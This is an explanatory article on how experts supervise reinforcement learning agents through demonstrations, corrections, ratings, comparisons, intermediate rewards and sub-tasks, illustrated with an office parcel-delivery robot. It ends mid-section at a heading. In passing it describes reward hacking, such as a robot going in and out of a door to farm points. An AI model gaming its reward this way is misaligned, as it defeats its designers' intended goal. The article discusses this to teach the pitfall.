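# Expert supervision in reinforcement learning: demonstrations, feedback, intermediate rewards and sub-tasks

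## How reinforcement learning works and where an expert can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a series of decisions by trying them out and receiving numerical rewards. The system has to discover which decisions lead to high rewards, whereas a classifier trained on labelled pictures is given the right answer for each one. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, video games, robots and language models. In its pure form, people supply only the reward. In practice, someone who knows the task often also demonstrates it, comments on the system's attempts, or splits the task into manageable parts. Expert supervision covers all help of this kind.

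The system that learns and acts is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent is in a state (where it is, what it is holding, which doors are open) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that may be zero. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The horizon is the number of steps in one attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward over that attempt. This set-up is called a Markov decision process when the next state depends only on the current state and action. Real sensors rarely show the whole state (a camera cannot see through a closed door, for example), so many agents also keep a memory of earlier observations.

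Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the agent's objective as an expected sum of rewards. Spelled out term by term, it is:

V_π(s₀) = E [ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, each a is the action that the policy π picks, R is the reward for taking that action in that state, and T is the last step. E is the average over all the ways an attempt could go, because both the policy and the environment may involve chance. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes V.

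Suppose an office robot must fetch a parcel. The errand has ten sub-tasks: leave the charging dock, cross to the lift, ride down, reach reception, pick up the parcel, return to the lift, ride up, reach the right office, open the door and put the parcel on the desk. If each sub-task takes ten steps, the horizon is 100. At every step the robot has four possible moves: go forward, turn left, turn right or use its arm. It receives a reward of 1 at the end if the parcel is on the desk and 0 otherwise. With this reward, V is the probability that the robot completes the errand.

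### Why reward alone can be slow

In the hardest version of the errand, only one of the 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of moves (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) works, so a robot moving at random would need roughly that many attempts on average to succeed once. Real offices allow more than one route, but the expected number of attempts is still about 10³⁰ if two of the four moves would work at every step, and about three trillion if three would.

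Learning agents do improve on random guessing, of course. The trouble is that they need some reward before they can start. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out the standard update rules, and the errand can be run through them by hand. One method, REINFORCE, adjusts the policy's parameters w after an attempt. Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, the rule for each move is:

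w ← w + G ∇ ln π(a|s)

The term ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make action a more likely in state s, and G is the return that followed. Failed errands have a G of zero, so they produce no adjustment, and the policy stays the same however many there are.

Another common method, Q-learning, estimates the expected return from each action in each state. After every move, it shifts the estimate for that move towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate in the next state. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay there until the first success, which raises only the estimate for the final move. Each further success passes some of the value back one more move, so the robot needs about a hundred successes before its first move looks better than the alternatives. Storing old attempts and replaying them speeds up this backward spread considerably,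 but cannot produce the first success.

Exploration, which means trying actions whose value the agent does not yet know, creates a further difficulty. An agent has to explore to avoid repeating whatever it happened to find first, but constant exploration keeps disrupting its progress. A simple compromise is to take the best action found so far most of the time and a random one the rest of the time. Suppose the robot already knew the first fifty moves of the errand and picked at random on one step in ten. With only one right move per step, it would get through those fifty steps without a mistake in about 2% of its attempts, and it would learn nothing about the second half from the others.

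Murphy calls rewards sparse when nearly every state and action earns zero, and notes that such tasks can be hard even when the reward function is entirely correct. The usual example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses it as a running example because points come so rarely. Even on easier video games, an agent may need millions of training samples. Collecting them in a simulator is a matter of computing power, but an office robot that takes five minutes per errand would need nine and a half years of continuous work for a million attempts.

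### Where the expert comes in

Najar and Chetouani mainly distinguish between demonstration, in which the teacher carries out the task, and advice, in which the teacher does not. The distinction matters because more people know something useful about a task than can do it themselves.

To give a demonstration, the expert drives the robot through the errand, perhaps with a joystick, while the robot records the state and the chosen move at each of the 100 steps. The simplest way to use this recording is behaviour cloning, in which the agent trains its policy to predict the expert's moves. The expert must be able to do the errand through the robot's body and controls, which is a different skill from carrying a parcel upstairs. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that some tasks are too hard for people to perform well,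 and that machines with many joints and an unhuman shape are especially awkward to steer. One way to avoid steering the robot is to show the agent a video of a person fetching the parcel by hand. This makes the expert's job easy, but the video contains no robot moves, so the agent has to work out which of its own moves would have the same effect.

With corrections, the robot attempts the errand and the expert supplies a better move where it goes wrong. The expert doesn't have to control the robot throughout, but does have to know what to do in situations a competent person would never have gotten into, such as a robot wedged behind the reception desk with its arm against the wall. Blocking dangerous moves without suggesting better ones demands less of the expert, who only has to anticipate danger. Engineers can then use the blocked moves to train a classifier that later takes over the blocking.

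Ratings demand less skill at the controls. The expert watches the robot and rates its actions as good or bad, or with a number. Zhang and colleagues, in the 2021 survey, compare this to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it. But judging is not trivial. At step 37, the expert has to decide whether a left turn in a corridor brings the parcel closer to the desk, quickly enough for the rating to attach to the right move.

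An expert can compare behaviours without using a rating scale, by watching two recordings and picking the better one. The agent's designers typically use many such choices to train a reward model, which then scores behaviour that no human has looked at. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey describes 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues in which the clips lasted one to two seconds and people gave feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. The expert must be able to see a difference that matters between the recordings. Two short clips of a robot crossing the same corridor may look equally good, even if the robot in one of them is heading for the wrong lift.

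Rewarding steps on the way means giving partial credit before the errand is over. The expert might award a point for each of the ten stages, or judge every move, which is known as process supervision. This can shorten the search enormously. A ten-step stage has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. If the robot keeps what it has learned at each stage and goes on from there, it has about ten million sequences to try across all ten stages, instead of 10⁶⁰. But the expert has to know which intermediate states are on the way to the goal, and foresee what else the robot could do to earn the same points.

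The expert can also name the sub-tasks and say when each is finished, leaving the robot to work out the moves. The agent then learns a sub-policy for each sub-task and a meta-controller, a policy that chooses which sub-task comes next. This resembles rewarding the ten stages, but the division is now part of how the agent makes decisions, not only of how it is scored. The expert needs to understand how the task divides into sub-tasks, but even someone who has never touched the controls knows that the robot must pick up the parcel before it rides back up. In a version that needs little from the expert, Andreas and colleagues (2017) gave their agent only symbolic labels for the sub-tasks and let it learn the behaviour for each from reward.

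Finally, the expert may only check the result, which is called outcome supervision. In the errand example, a person or a sensor checks whether the parcel is on the desk. This requires the least knowledge of how to do the errand, but the expert must still know what counts as finishing it properly, because the parcel could be on the desk but crushed, with a door left open and a colleague knocked over in the corridor.

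### Sample efficiency and label efficiency

An agent is sample-efficient if it needs few attempts, or few steps in the environment, to reach a given level of performance, and label-efficient if it needs little expert effort to do so. People often call both "efficiency" without distinguishing them. The table shows how each kind of help uses the expert's time in the errand.

| Kind of help | What the expert supplies | When |
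|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 100 moves per demonstration | Usually before the robot practises |
| Correction | Up to 100 better moves per attempt | As the robot practises, or on recordings |
| Rating | Up to 100 ratings per attempt | As the robot practises, or on recordings |
| Comparison | One choice per pair of clips | On a selection of clips |
| Intermediate reward | Ten scoring rules, or up to 100 verdicts per attempt | Once for rules, repeatedly for verdicts |
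| Sub-tasks | Ten names and ten finishing conditions | Once, in the simplest case |
| Check of the result | One verdict per attempt, or one automatic test | Repeatedly for verdicts, once for a test |

Najar and Chetouani distinguish general advice, which a teacher can write down before learning starts, from contextual advice, which only makes sense at a particular moment of the task. General advice takes the teacher the same effort however long the robot practises, but contextual advice can take more with every attempt.

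A method can therefore save expert time but require many more attempts by the robot, or the reverse. Cloning a policy from 1,000 demonstrations requires no trial and error by the robot, but the expert must make 100,000 moves. A pressure sensor on the desk takes almost no expert time, but the robot may need more attempts than it can make before it wears out. Rating every step is a compromise that can still require both many attempts and a lot of expert time: 10,000 attempts would need a million ratings, or about 556 hours of work at two seconds each. The number of labels is only a rough measure of the demand on experts, because a demonstration by a surgeon is not equivalent to a comparison by a passer-by. Hours of expert time, with a note of whose hours they are, would be a better measure.

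### How much of the solution should the expert supply?

Controllability and reward hacking also affect the choice of guidance. Controllability is how far people can determine, predict and later change what the agent has learned to do. The robot can deliver every parcel and still be hard to control, for instance if nobody can get it to take a different route without retraining it from scratch. Reward hacking is when an agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. If the robot gets a point each time it passes through the office door, it may learn to go in and out repeatedly.

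The particular methods reflect an old disagreement about how much of the solution the expert should supply and how much the agent should find. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) argued firmly for supplying a good deal. Very few techniques of their day scaled to larger problems, which they blamed on the difficulty of the general problem rather than a shortage of clever algorithms. They concluded that "we must give up *tabula rasa* learning techniques" and build in some bias to get learning going. Their list of ways to do so included easier practice problems, rewards for local progress, imitation and splitting the problem up. Most of the interesting robots they knew of relied to some extent on splitting the problem up.

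The opposing view is that people should specify the goal and let the agent work out how to reach it. An expert's opinion about good intermediate steps may be wrong, or right for a human and wrong for a robot, and an agent that is rewarded for those steps may pursue them at the expense of the goal. The best-known support for this view comes from Go. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 survey cites the finding by Silver and colleagues (2017) that a program which learned entirely by playing against itself beat an earlier one that had started by imitating human experts. But a beginner can learn more easily in Go than on the errand, because a player facing a copy of itself wins about half its games however badly it plays, so it always has some successes to learn from. The office robot has no such opponent, and its return is zero on every early attempt.

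The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of an expert's knowledge depends on where it is used. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore suggested giving robots "reflexes", simple built-in behaviours that keep them out of trouble at first and that better, learned behaviour can later override. A demonstration can work in the same way if the robot uses it as a starting policy and then practises for reward. By contrast, partial credit for passing through the door remains part of what the robot is trying to maximise, and more practice will not correct it, unless the designers remove it or construct it with care.

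## The case for demonstrations and corrections

An office robot that learns from reward alone cannot improve until it has delivered a parcel by luck. One recorded errand removes the need for that luck, because it contains a hundred moves that worked. Advocates' main argument for demonstrations is that an agent that copies an expert does not have to explore. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, add that a behaviour such as grasping an object is often simple to show but hard to write a reward for. The robot's reward is easy to write if only the parcel counts. But a designer who also cares about crushed parcels and injured colleagues has to think of each hazard in advance and choose a penalty for it, whereas someone steering the robot with a joystick just avoids them.

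### ALVINN and the problem of drift

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was an early system of this kind. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built it to steer a converted Chevy van. He trained the first version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on human driving. Each image was paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood on the campus at half a metre per second. The university's hand-built program drove the same course twice as fast, but its engineers had spent many months tuning it, while the network trained in half an hour.

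*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes the next version, in which the network learned from a person's driving. Its input was a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels. Its 30 output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and training adjusted the network so that its output matched the driver's steering. After about five minutes of training on a person driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in the training data. Pomerleau trained separate networks this way for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway.

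Pomerleau had already pointed out in 1988 that a good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of what the network sees when it strays to one side. To supply these missing views, he used software that shifted each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and adjusted the steering to match, so that one image became fifteen examples. He also kept a store of 200 varied scenes to train on, because a long straight stretch would otherwise make the network lose its ability to take bends.

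The shifted images worked because road geometry is simple enough that Pomerleau could calculate both what the camera would have seen from half a metre to the left and how a driver would have steered from there. There is no similar formula for what an expert would do with a robot stuck behind a reception desk.

### Behaviour cloning and its loss

ALVINN's second version is an example of behaviour cloning. Suppose there are n demonstrations of H steps each, where H is the horizon. The most direct measure of how well a policy π copies them is the share of recorded steps on which it picks a different move from the expert:

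L(π) = (1 / nH) × (number of recorded steps where π(s) ≠ a)

In practice, designers more often use the logarithmic loss, which also takes account of how confident the policy is:

L_log(π) = − Σ ln π(a|s), summed over all the recorded steps

If the policy gives the expert's move a probability of 99%, that step adds 0.01 to the loss. A probability of 50% adds 0.69, and one near zero adds a very large amount. Because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, a policy with a low loss over one errand has a high probability of making all 100 of the expert's moves.

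Neither formula contains a reward or anything about the robot's own attempts. Cloning is ordinary supervised learning, and engineers can use the same software and networks they would use to classify pictures.

### Why errors compound

Supervised learning normally relies on new cases resembling the ones in the training set. A robot that takes a wrong turn changes everything it sees from then on, unlike a classifier, whose mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph.

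Suppose the cloned robot picks a wrong move on 1% of steps in a 100-step errand. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. How much the mistakes matter depends on whether the robot can repair them. If it never recovers from its first mistake, the probability that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to an average of about 37 steps off course over the errand. (The two 37s coincide because the error rate is one in 100 and the errand has 100 steps.) If it repairs each mistake at once, it spends an average of about one step off course.

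The difference grows with the length of the task. On an errand of 200 steps, the robot that never recovers spends about 114 steps off course, and the one that repairs its mistakes spends two. In general, a mistake at step t can spoil all the steps that remain. With an error rate of ε per step, this adds up to roughly εH²/2 spoiled steps when ε is small. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard form of the result. Call the gap between the expert's expected return and the policy's the shortfall. If each step is worth at most 1, then for a cloned policy:

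shortfall ≤ H²ε

This is an upper limit, but some tasks show quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the program is wrong 1% of the time when the previous item is correct, his formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 predictions when it works from its own predictions.

### Corrections from the expert

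Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner actually reaches. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the designers train a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy attempts the task. For every state it reaches, the expert gives the move they would have made there.
3. The designers add these states and moves to all the data collected so far.
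4. They train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, they keep whichever policy does best in validation.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as asking "Do I agree with the learner's action?" and supplying a better one if not. After a few rounds, the dataset includes states where the robot is wedged behind the desk, along with the actions that get it out. The designers can also let the expert choose some of the actions in the early rounds, since the first policies reach states that later ones will avoid, and labelling those states wastes the expert's time.

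The proof that this works comes from online learning theory, which studies learners that face a new batch of cases each round. A learning method is "no-regret" if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has this property for certain well-behaved losses. Each round's loss is measured on states the current policy visited, so a low average means that at least one of the policies does well in the states it reaches. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that other no-regret methods have similar guarantees, including gradient descent on each new batch, which is convenient for large networks that are slow to retrain.

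For the best policy that DAgger finds, the guarantee is:

shortfall ≤ uHε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate that any single policy could have achieved over the states visited in all the rounds. The new quantity, u, measures recoverability as the largest loss a single wrong move can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A wrong turn in a corridor takes a step or two to undo, so u is about 2. A parcel dropped down the lift shaft can't be recovered, so u may be as large as the number of steps left, which brings back the H² of plain cloning. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on whether an expert could recover from a wrong move with little loss.

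Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the correct steering for about 1,000 images per lap. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart hardly ever fell off after five rounds, and never did after fifteen. The game updates steering five times a second, so fifteen laps come to about 50 minutes of labelled driving, which seems a modest amount of expert time.

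The second test of DAgger used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a policy cloned from it had no example to follow when Mario was pressed against one, and he often stayed stuck. DAgger's policies learned to get unstuck because they kept getting stuck during training, and the planner labeled what to do there. The best of them covered about 3,000 of the 4,200 to 4,300 units in a typical stage. But this took 20 rounds of 5,000 labels each. The planner could supply all 100,000 labels automatically, while a person who took two seconds over each would need about 56 hours.

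On a third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong guess there changes only a small part of what the program sees next, so DAgger has fewer compounding errors to prevent.

DAgger also has practical drawbacks. The expert often has to give advice without seeing it carried out, and a partly trained policy is in control while the data is collected, which can be dangerous in a real vehicle, though not in a video game.

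### Does cloning really need corrections?

The contrast between H² and H became the standard argument for corrections over plain demonstrations. Foster and colleagues challenged it. They began by writing the old bound in terms of the number of demonstrations n, instead of an error rate:

shortfall ≲ R × H × ln(|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward available in one attempt, |Π| is the number of different policies the learner can choose from, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. (The sign ≲ leaves out a constant factor.) They then proved that when an expert always makes the same move in the same state, a policy trained with the logarithmic loss satisfies:

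shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The factor of H no longer appears. For the office robot, R is 1. If it could choose from a million policies and δ were 5%, about 1,400 demonstrations would guarantee a success rate within ten percentage points of the expert's, whether the errand took 100 steps or 1,000. A real network can represent far more than a million policies, so the exact number of demonstrations means little, but how it scales is informative.

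The proof avoids compounding by counting attempts in which the learner and the expert disagree at least once, instead of counting wrong moves. The probability of such an attempt is the same whichever of them is choosing the moves, because they make the same moves and pass through the same states until they first disagree. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to estimate it, and the learner loses at most R on each such attempt. The older argument started from an error rate per step, so it had to allow for the worst case, in which each error ruins a different attempt.

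With a 1% error rate, the robot in the errand departs from the expert at some point in 63% of its attempts. By this measure, its policy is badly trained, and more demonstrations should help.

The choice of loss matters because training is never perfect. Foster and colleagues show that counting mismatched moves would work as well as the logarithmic loss if the policy matched every move in the recordings. If training stops slightly short of that, the remaining error can again be multiplied by H when the loss counts mismatches, but not when it is logarithmic.

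The first condition for this result is that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern networks do. If it has separate parameters for each step, a longer task has more parameters to learn, so ln|Π| grows with H. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed for a given shortfall grows with the horizon.

| | Total reward is at most 1 | Each step is worth up to 1 |
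|---|---|---|
| Same parameters at every step | No growth | In proportion to H |
| Separate parameters for each step | In proportion to H | In proportion to H² |

With shared parameters and rewards at every step, cloning's error therefore grows at a rate that only interactive methods such as DAgger had been known to achieve. Foster and colleagues also constructed tasks on which no method can do better than this, even if it can consult the expert throughout and mistakes are easy to undo. DAgger still has an advantage when the parameters are separate.

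The second condition is that the learner's set of policies must include the expert's, which is a demanding assumption when the expert is a person. Someone steering the office robot may slow down because they hear a colleague coming. If the robot has no microphone, no policy it can represent will slow down at the right moments. With a mismatch like this, the factor of H can return, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

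When an expert's moves vary, the shortfall shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If each step is worth up to 1, the number needed can also grow with H², and consulting the expert does not avoid this in the worst case. The growth drops back to H if no single move can change the expected return by more than a fixed amount. The slow 1/√n term depends on how much the expert's choices differ in value. An expert who picks at random between two equally good corridors adds nothing to it, but most people add to it because they sometimes make good moves and sometimes poor ones.

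Foster and colleagues tested the theory on tasks whose length they could vary. As they raised the horizon from 50 steps to 500, the shortfall stayed about the same on Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk. It fell slightly on the Atari shooting game BeamRider, perhaps because longer recordings contain more moves to learn from. It rose on a task of closing brackets in the right order, and a little in a simple car game. They suggest the shortfall rose because the expert's policy itself becomes more complicated in longer versions of those two tasks, and they found some support for this in the size of the experts' network weights.

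These tests are a fair check of the mathematics but weak evidence about learning from people. The experts were neural networks, and nearly all of them gave a fixed response to each state. The learners had the same architecture as the experts, so both conditions held by design.

### Continuous actions

The office robot picks one of four moves, and a language model picks one word-piece from a fixed list, but a robot arm can set each joint to any angle within a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this makes a great difference. The argument that removed the factor of H relies on the learner making exactly the expert's move most of the time. With continuous actions, a learner can get closer and closer to the right angle and still practically never hit it exactly, so it disagrees with the expert at every step,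 and a bound based on the frequency of disagreement guarantees nothing.

They go on to prove that small errors can grow exponentially. Their first result covers "simple" policies, which respond smoothly to the current state, with at most some random noise that is the same in every state. On some tasks, the error of any such policy when it runs by itself is larger than its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05ᴴ, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This happens even though the system settles down after any disturbance, both when left alone and when the expert is in control. If the system is unstable when left alone, the factor can be 2ᴴ for any method that learns only from recordings, whatever kind of policy it uses.

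Suppose a robot must learn to balance a tray from recordings of an expert who always keeps it level. The recordings never show which way the arm must move to correct a tilt. Depending on the tray's mechanics, moving the arm to the left could correct the tilt or make it worse. The recordings look identical in both cases, and any smooth response that the robot learns will amplify small tilts in at least one of them. A learner that knew the mechanics could choose a response that works.

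In simulations of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations kept falling during training while its error in operation rose. Designers who test a policy only on more recordings could easily miss this. Random noise did better than every trained policy because the system recovered by itself when nothing systematically pushed it off course.

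Policies that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time (action chunking) did much better in the simulations, as did diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Both were already popular in robotics, usually on the grounds that they can represent several ways of doing a task. Even plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states, for instance because someone adds random disturbances while the expert is steering. Pomerleau's shifted road images served much the same purpose.

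The two papers do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about actions. Foster and colleagues' simulated Walker2d robot has continuous joints, yet its errors did not grow with the horizon. That suggests the bad cases are avoidable in practice, though it does not show how common they are on real robots. The old argument that cloning is bound to compound its errors is now much weaker for discrete choices, but compounding remains a serious concern in physical control, where a designer has good reason to collect disturbed demonstrations or corrections.

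### When it helps to ask the expert

Foster and colleagues expect corrections to be useful in practice, and they constructed three small examples in which corrections help for reasons other than the horizon. In the first, the expert's opening move follows a very complicated pattern, but the second move can repair any opening. A learner with only recordings has to learn that pattern, while a learner using DAgger can open badly and learn the easy repair in very few attempts.

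In the second example, the expert says how much worse each available move would be, instead of only naming the best one. This can save an arbitrarily large number of demonstrations, but only if the expert scores the moves in states the learner has reached. Adding the same scores to the expert's own recorded demonstrations does not help.

In the third example, one state would immediately reveal which of two policies the expert is following, but the expert never visits it. Neither cloning nor DAgger exploits this state, because neither deliberately seeks out informative states. A learner that visits it on purpose and asks the expert what to do there can finish in a handful of attempts. Foster and colleagues admit that these examples are somewhat contrived. Still, the examples suggest that expert time is best spent on questions that would resolve uncertainty about the expert's policy, whereas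 DAgger in its basic form asks about every step. DAgger can also ask about whole sub-tasks instead of single moves, which reduces the number of questions.

### Inferring the reward behind a demonstration

A cloned policy copies the expert's actions but not their purpose. If an agent learns to run an errand in an office this way and the office moves to a new building, the copied moves are useless, although the purpose of the errand is the same. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover that purpose by looking for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. It then trains an agent on that reward with standard reinforcement learning.

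Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). In every state, the reward must make the expected return from the expert's move at least as high as from any other. But a reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, since it makes all behaviour equally good. So does any constant reward when the number of steps is fixed, and doubling a reward that fits gives another that fits. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred small ones that make the expert's moves better than the alternatives by a wide margin.

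Ambiguity between plausible rewards is more troublesome. Suppose that in every recording the robot takes the main corridor rather than cutting through the kitchen. The expert may have wanted the shortest route, or to keep the robot away from hot drinks, or to keep it on carpet because its wheels slip on tiles. Each of these explains the recordings perfectly, but they lead to different behaviour when the main corridor is closed.

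In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng showed that the agent can sometimes do without the right answer. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, such as distance travelled or time spent in the kitchen. Write μ(π) for the expected total of each feature over an attempt by policy π, and w for the unknown weights, scaled so that their length is at most 1. The return is then w · μ(π), and it follows that:

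|return of expert − return of π| ≤ ‖μ(expert) − μ(π)‖

An agent that, on average, travels as far as the expert and spends as long in the kitchen therefore earns about the same return, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly finds the weights that most favour the expert over the policies found so far, then trains a new policy for those weights. But the guarantee covers only the listed features. If the list omits collisions with colleagues, the agent can match the expert on every listed feature and still run into them.

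Both methods become awkward when the expert makes mistakes, since few useful rewards make a clumsy demonstration optimal. Ziebart and colleagues addressed this in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). In the simplest case, where moves have predictable effects, they assume that the expert follows a route τ with a probability that rises with its total reward:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ))

The expert takes one route about 2.7 times as often as another if it is worth 1 more, and about 22,000 times as often if it is worth 10 more. The designers then look for the weights that make the recorded routes most probable. The method is called maximum entropy because, of all the probability distributions over routes whose average features match the expert's, it uses the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond that match.

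Training on an inferred reward also helps with drift, provided that the agent can practise. It then meets the consequences of its own mistakes and can learn its way back to the corridor without asking anyone. Foster and colleagues point to earlier work showing that errors grow more slowly with the horizon when the learner can interact with the environment or knows how it behaves. Practice is essential to this benefit: Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential bounds apply to inverse reinforcement learning as much as to cloning if the agent has only the recordings. So some of the trial and error that demonstrations were meant to avoid comes back, although an inferred reward is often less sparse than a single point at the end. (Designers can also combine demonstrations with a reward that they write themselves.)

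The ambiguity remains under maximum entropy. Adding the same amount to the reward of every route leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the three explanations for avoiding the kitchen still fit the existing recordings equally well. More recordings of the same route would not help to choose between them, but a single errand with the main corridor closed would, because the expert would have to either cross the kitchen or take a long detour around it.

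## The case for ratings and comparisons

The case for ratings and comparisons is that people can recognise good and bad behaviour even if they can't produce it. Someone who sees the robot drive through the kitchen can object straight away, whereas recordings of an expert who always avoids the kitchen don't show why. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, point to animal training as proof that the approach can work. People have used simple positive and negative signals to train animals to detect explosives and cancer, which no trainer could demonstrate.

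Like corrections, judgements concern situations that the agent itself has reached. But when a robot is wedged behind the reception desk, the expert only has to judge whether its latest move helped, and doesn't have to know the right one. Judging is also quick. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of video clips.

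### Predicting the trainer's ratings

MacGlashan and colleagues warn that treating ratings as rewards and training the agent to maximise the total often produces loops, like the office robot going in and out of a door to collect points.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed a different approach called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The agent uses the ratings so far to train a model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how the trainer would rate action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted rating:

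chosen action = the a with the largest Ĥ(s, a)

The agent doesn't add up future ratings the way Q-learning adds up future rewards, because the trainer has already taken the future into account. A person praises a left turn towards the lift because the lift leads to the parcel. The problem therefore becomes ordinary supervised learning, and the robot can start to improve after its first rating, without waiting for its first delivery.

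Matching each rating to the right move takes care because people typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to rate. In that time, a robot that makes 30 decisions a second takes another 6 to 24 steps. TAMER therefore divides each rating among the recent moves. Training sessions can still be short. When Knox and Stone asked people to train an agent to play Tetris, they allowed about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the real experiment.

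### Ratings that depend on the learner

TAMER assumes that a trainer would give the same move the same rating regardless of how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50.

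In that third round, people rewarded a mediocre first step if it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and punished it otherwise. Everyone saw the same step, but its average rating was 9.8 for dogs that had previously been bad, −18.3 for those that had been alright and −10.8 for those that had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a rating is closer to what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

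A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected return if the agent follows its usual policy from s. Suppose the robot reaches a junction where the direct corridor gives it a 90% chance of completing the errand, a detour 50% and the kitchen 20%. If the robot nearly always chooses the kitchen, the detour has an advantage of about 0.3 and deserves praise. Once the robot nearly always takes the direct corridor, the detour's advantage falls to about −0.4. The direct corridor's advantage is then close to zero, so the trainer can stop praising it.

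Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the trainer's rating f where REINFORCE has the return G:

w ← w + α f ∇ ln π(a|s)

The learning rate, α, controls the size of each adjustment. If the ratings equal the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. COACH can also apply a rating to a series of earlier moves, giving older ones less weight.

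The dog experiment is good evidence that ratings depend on the agent's policy, but weaker evidence that they equal the advantage. If they did, a dog that had always taken the alright route should have received about zero for taking it again. Instead, participants punished it at least as much as the dogs that had gotten worse.

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train a small wheeled robot that chose a move every 33 milliseconds from camera images. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between two objects, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts. One required the trainer to reward a long series of earlier moves, which TAMER does not allow. TAMER failed at the other, going back and forth between two objects, because it tended to forget earlier lessons. In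 a separate demonstration of this forgetting, the trainer praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and later praised it once for doing the same. TAMER treated the single instance of praise as evidence that staying still was worth less than it had predicted, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any praise for a move makes that move more likely. However, the comparison was not neutral, because the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used teaching strategies that COACH supports.

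In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH could behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including ratings equal to the advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

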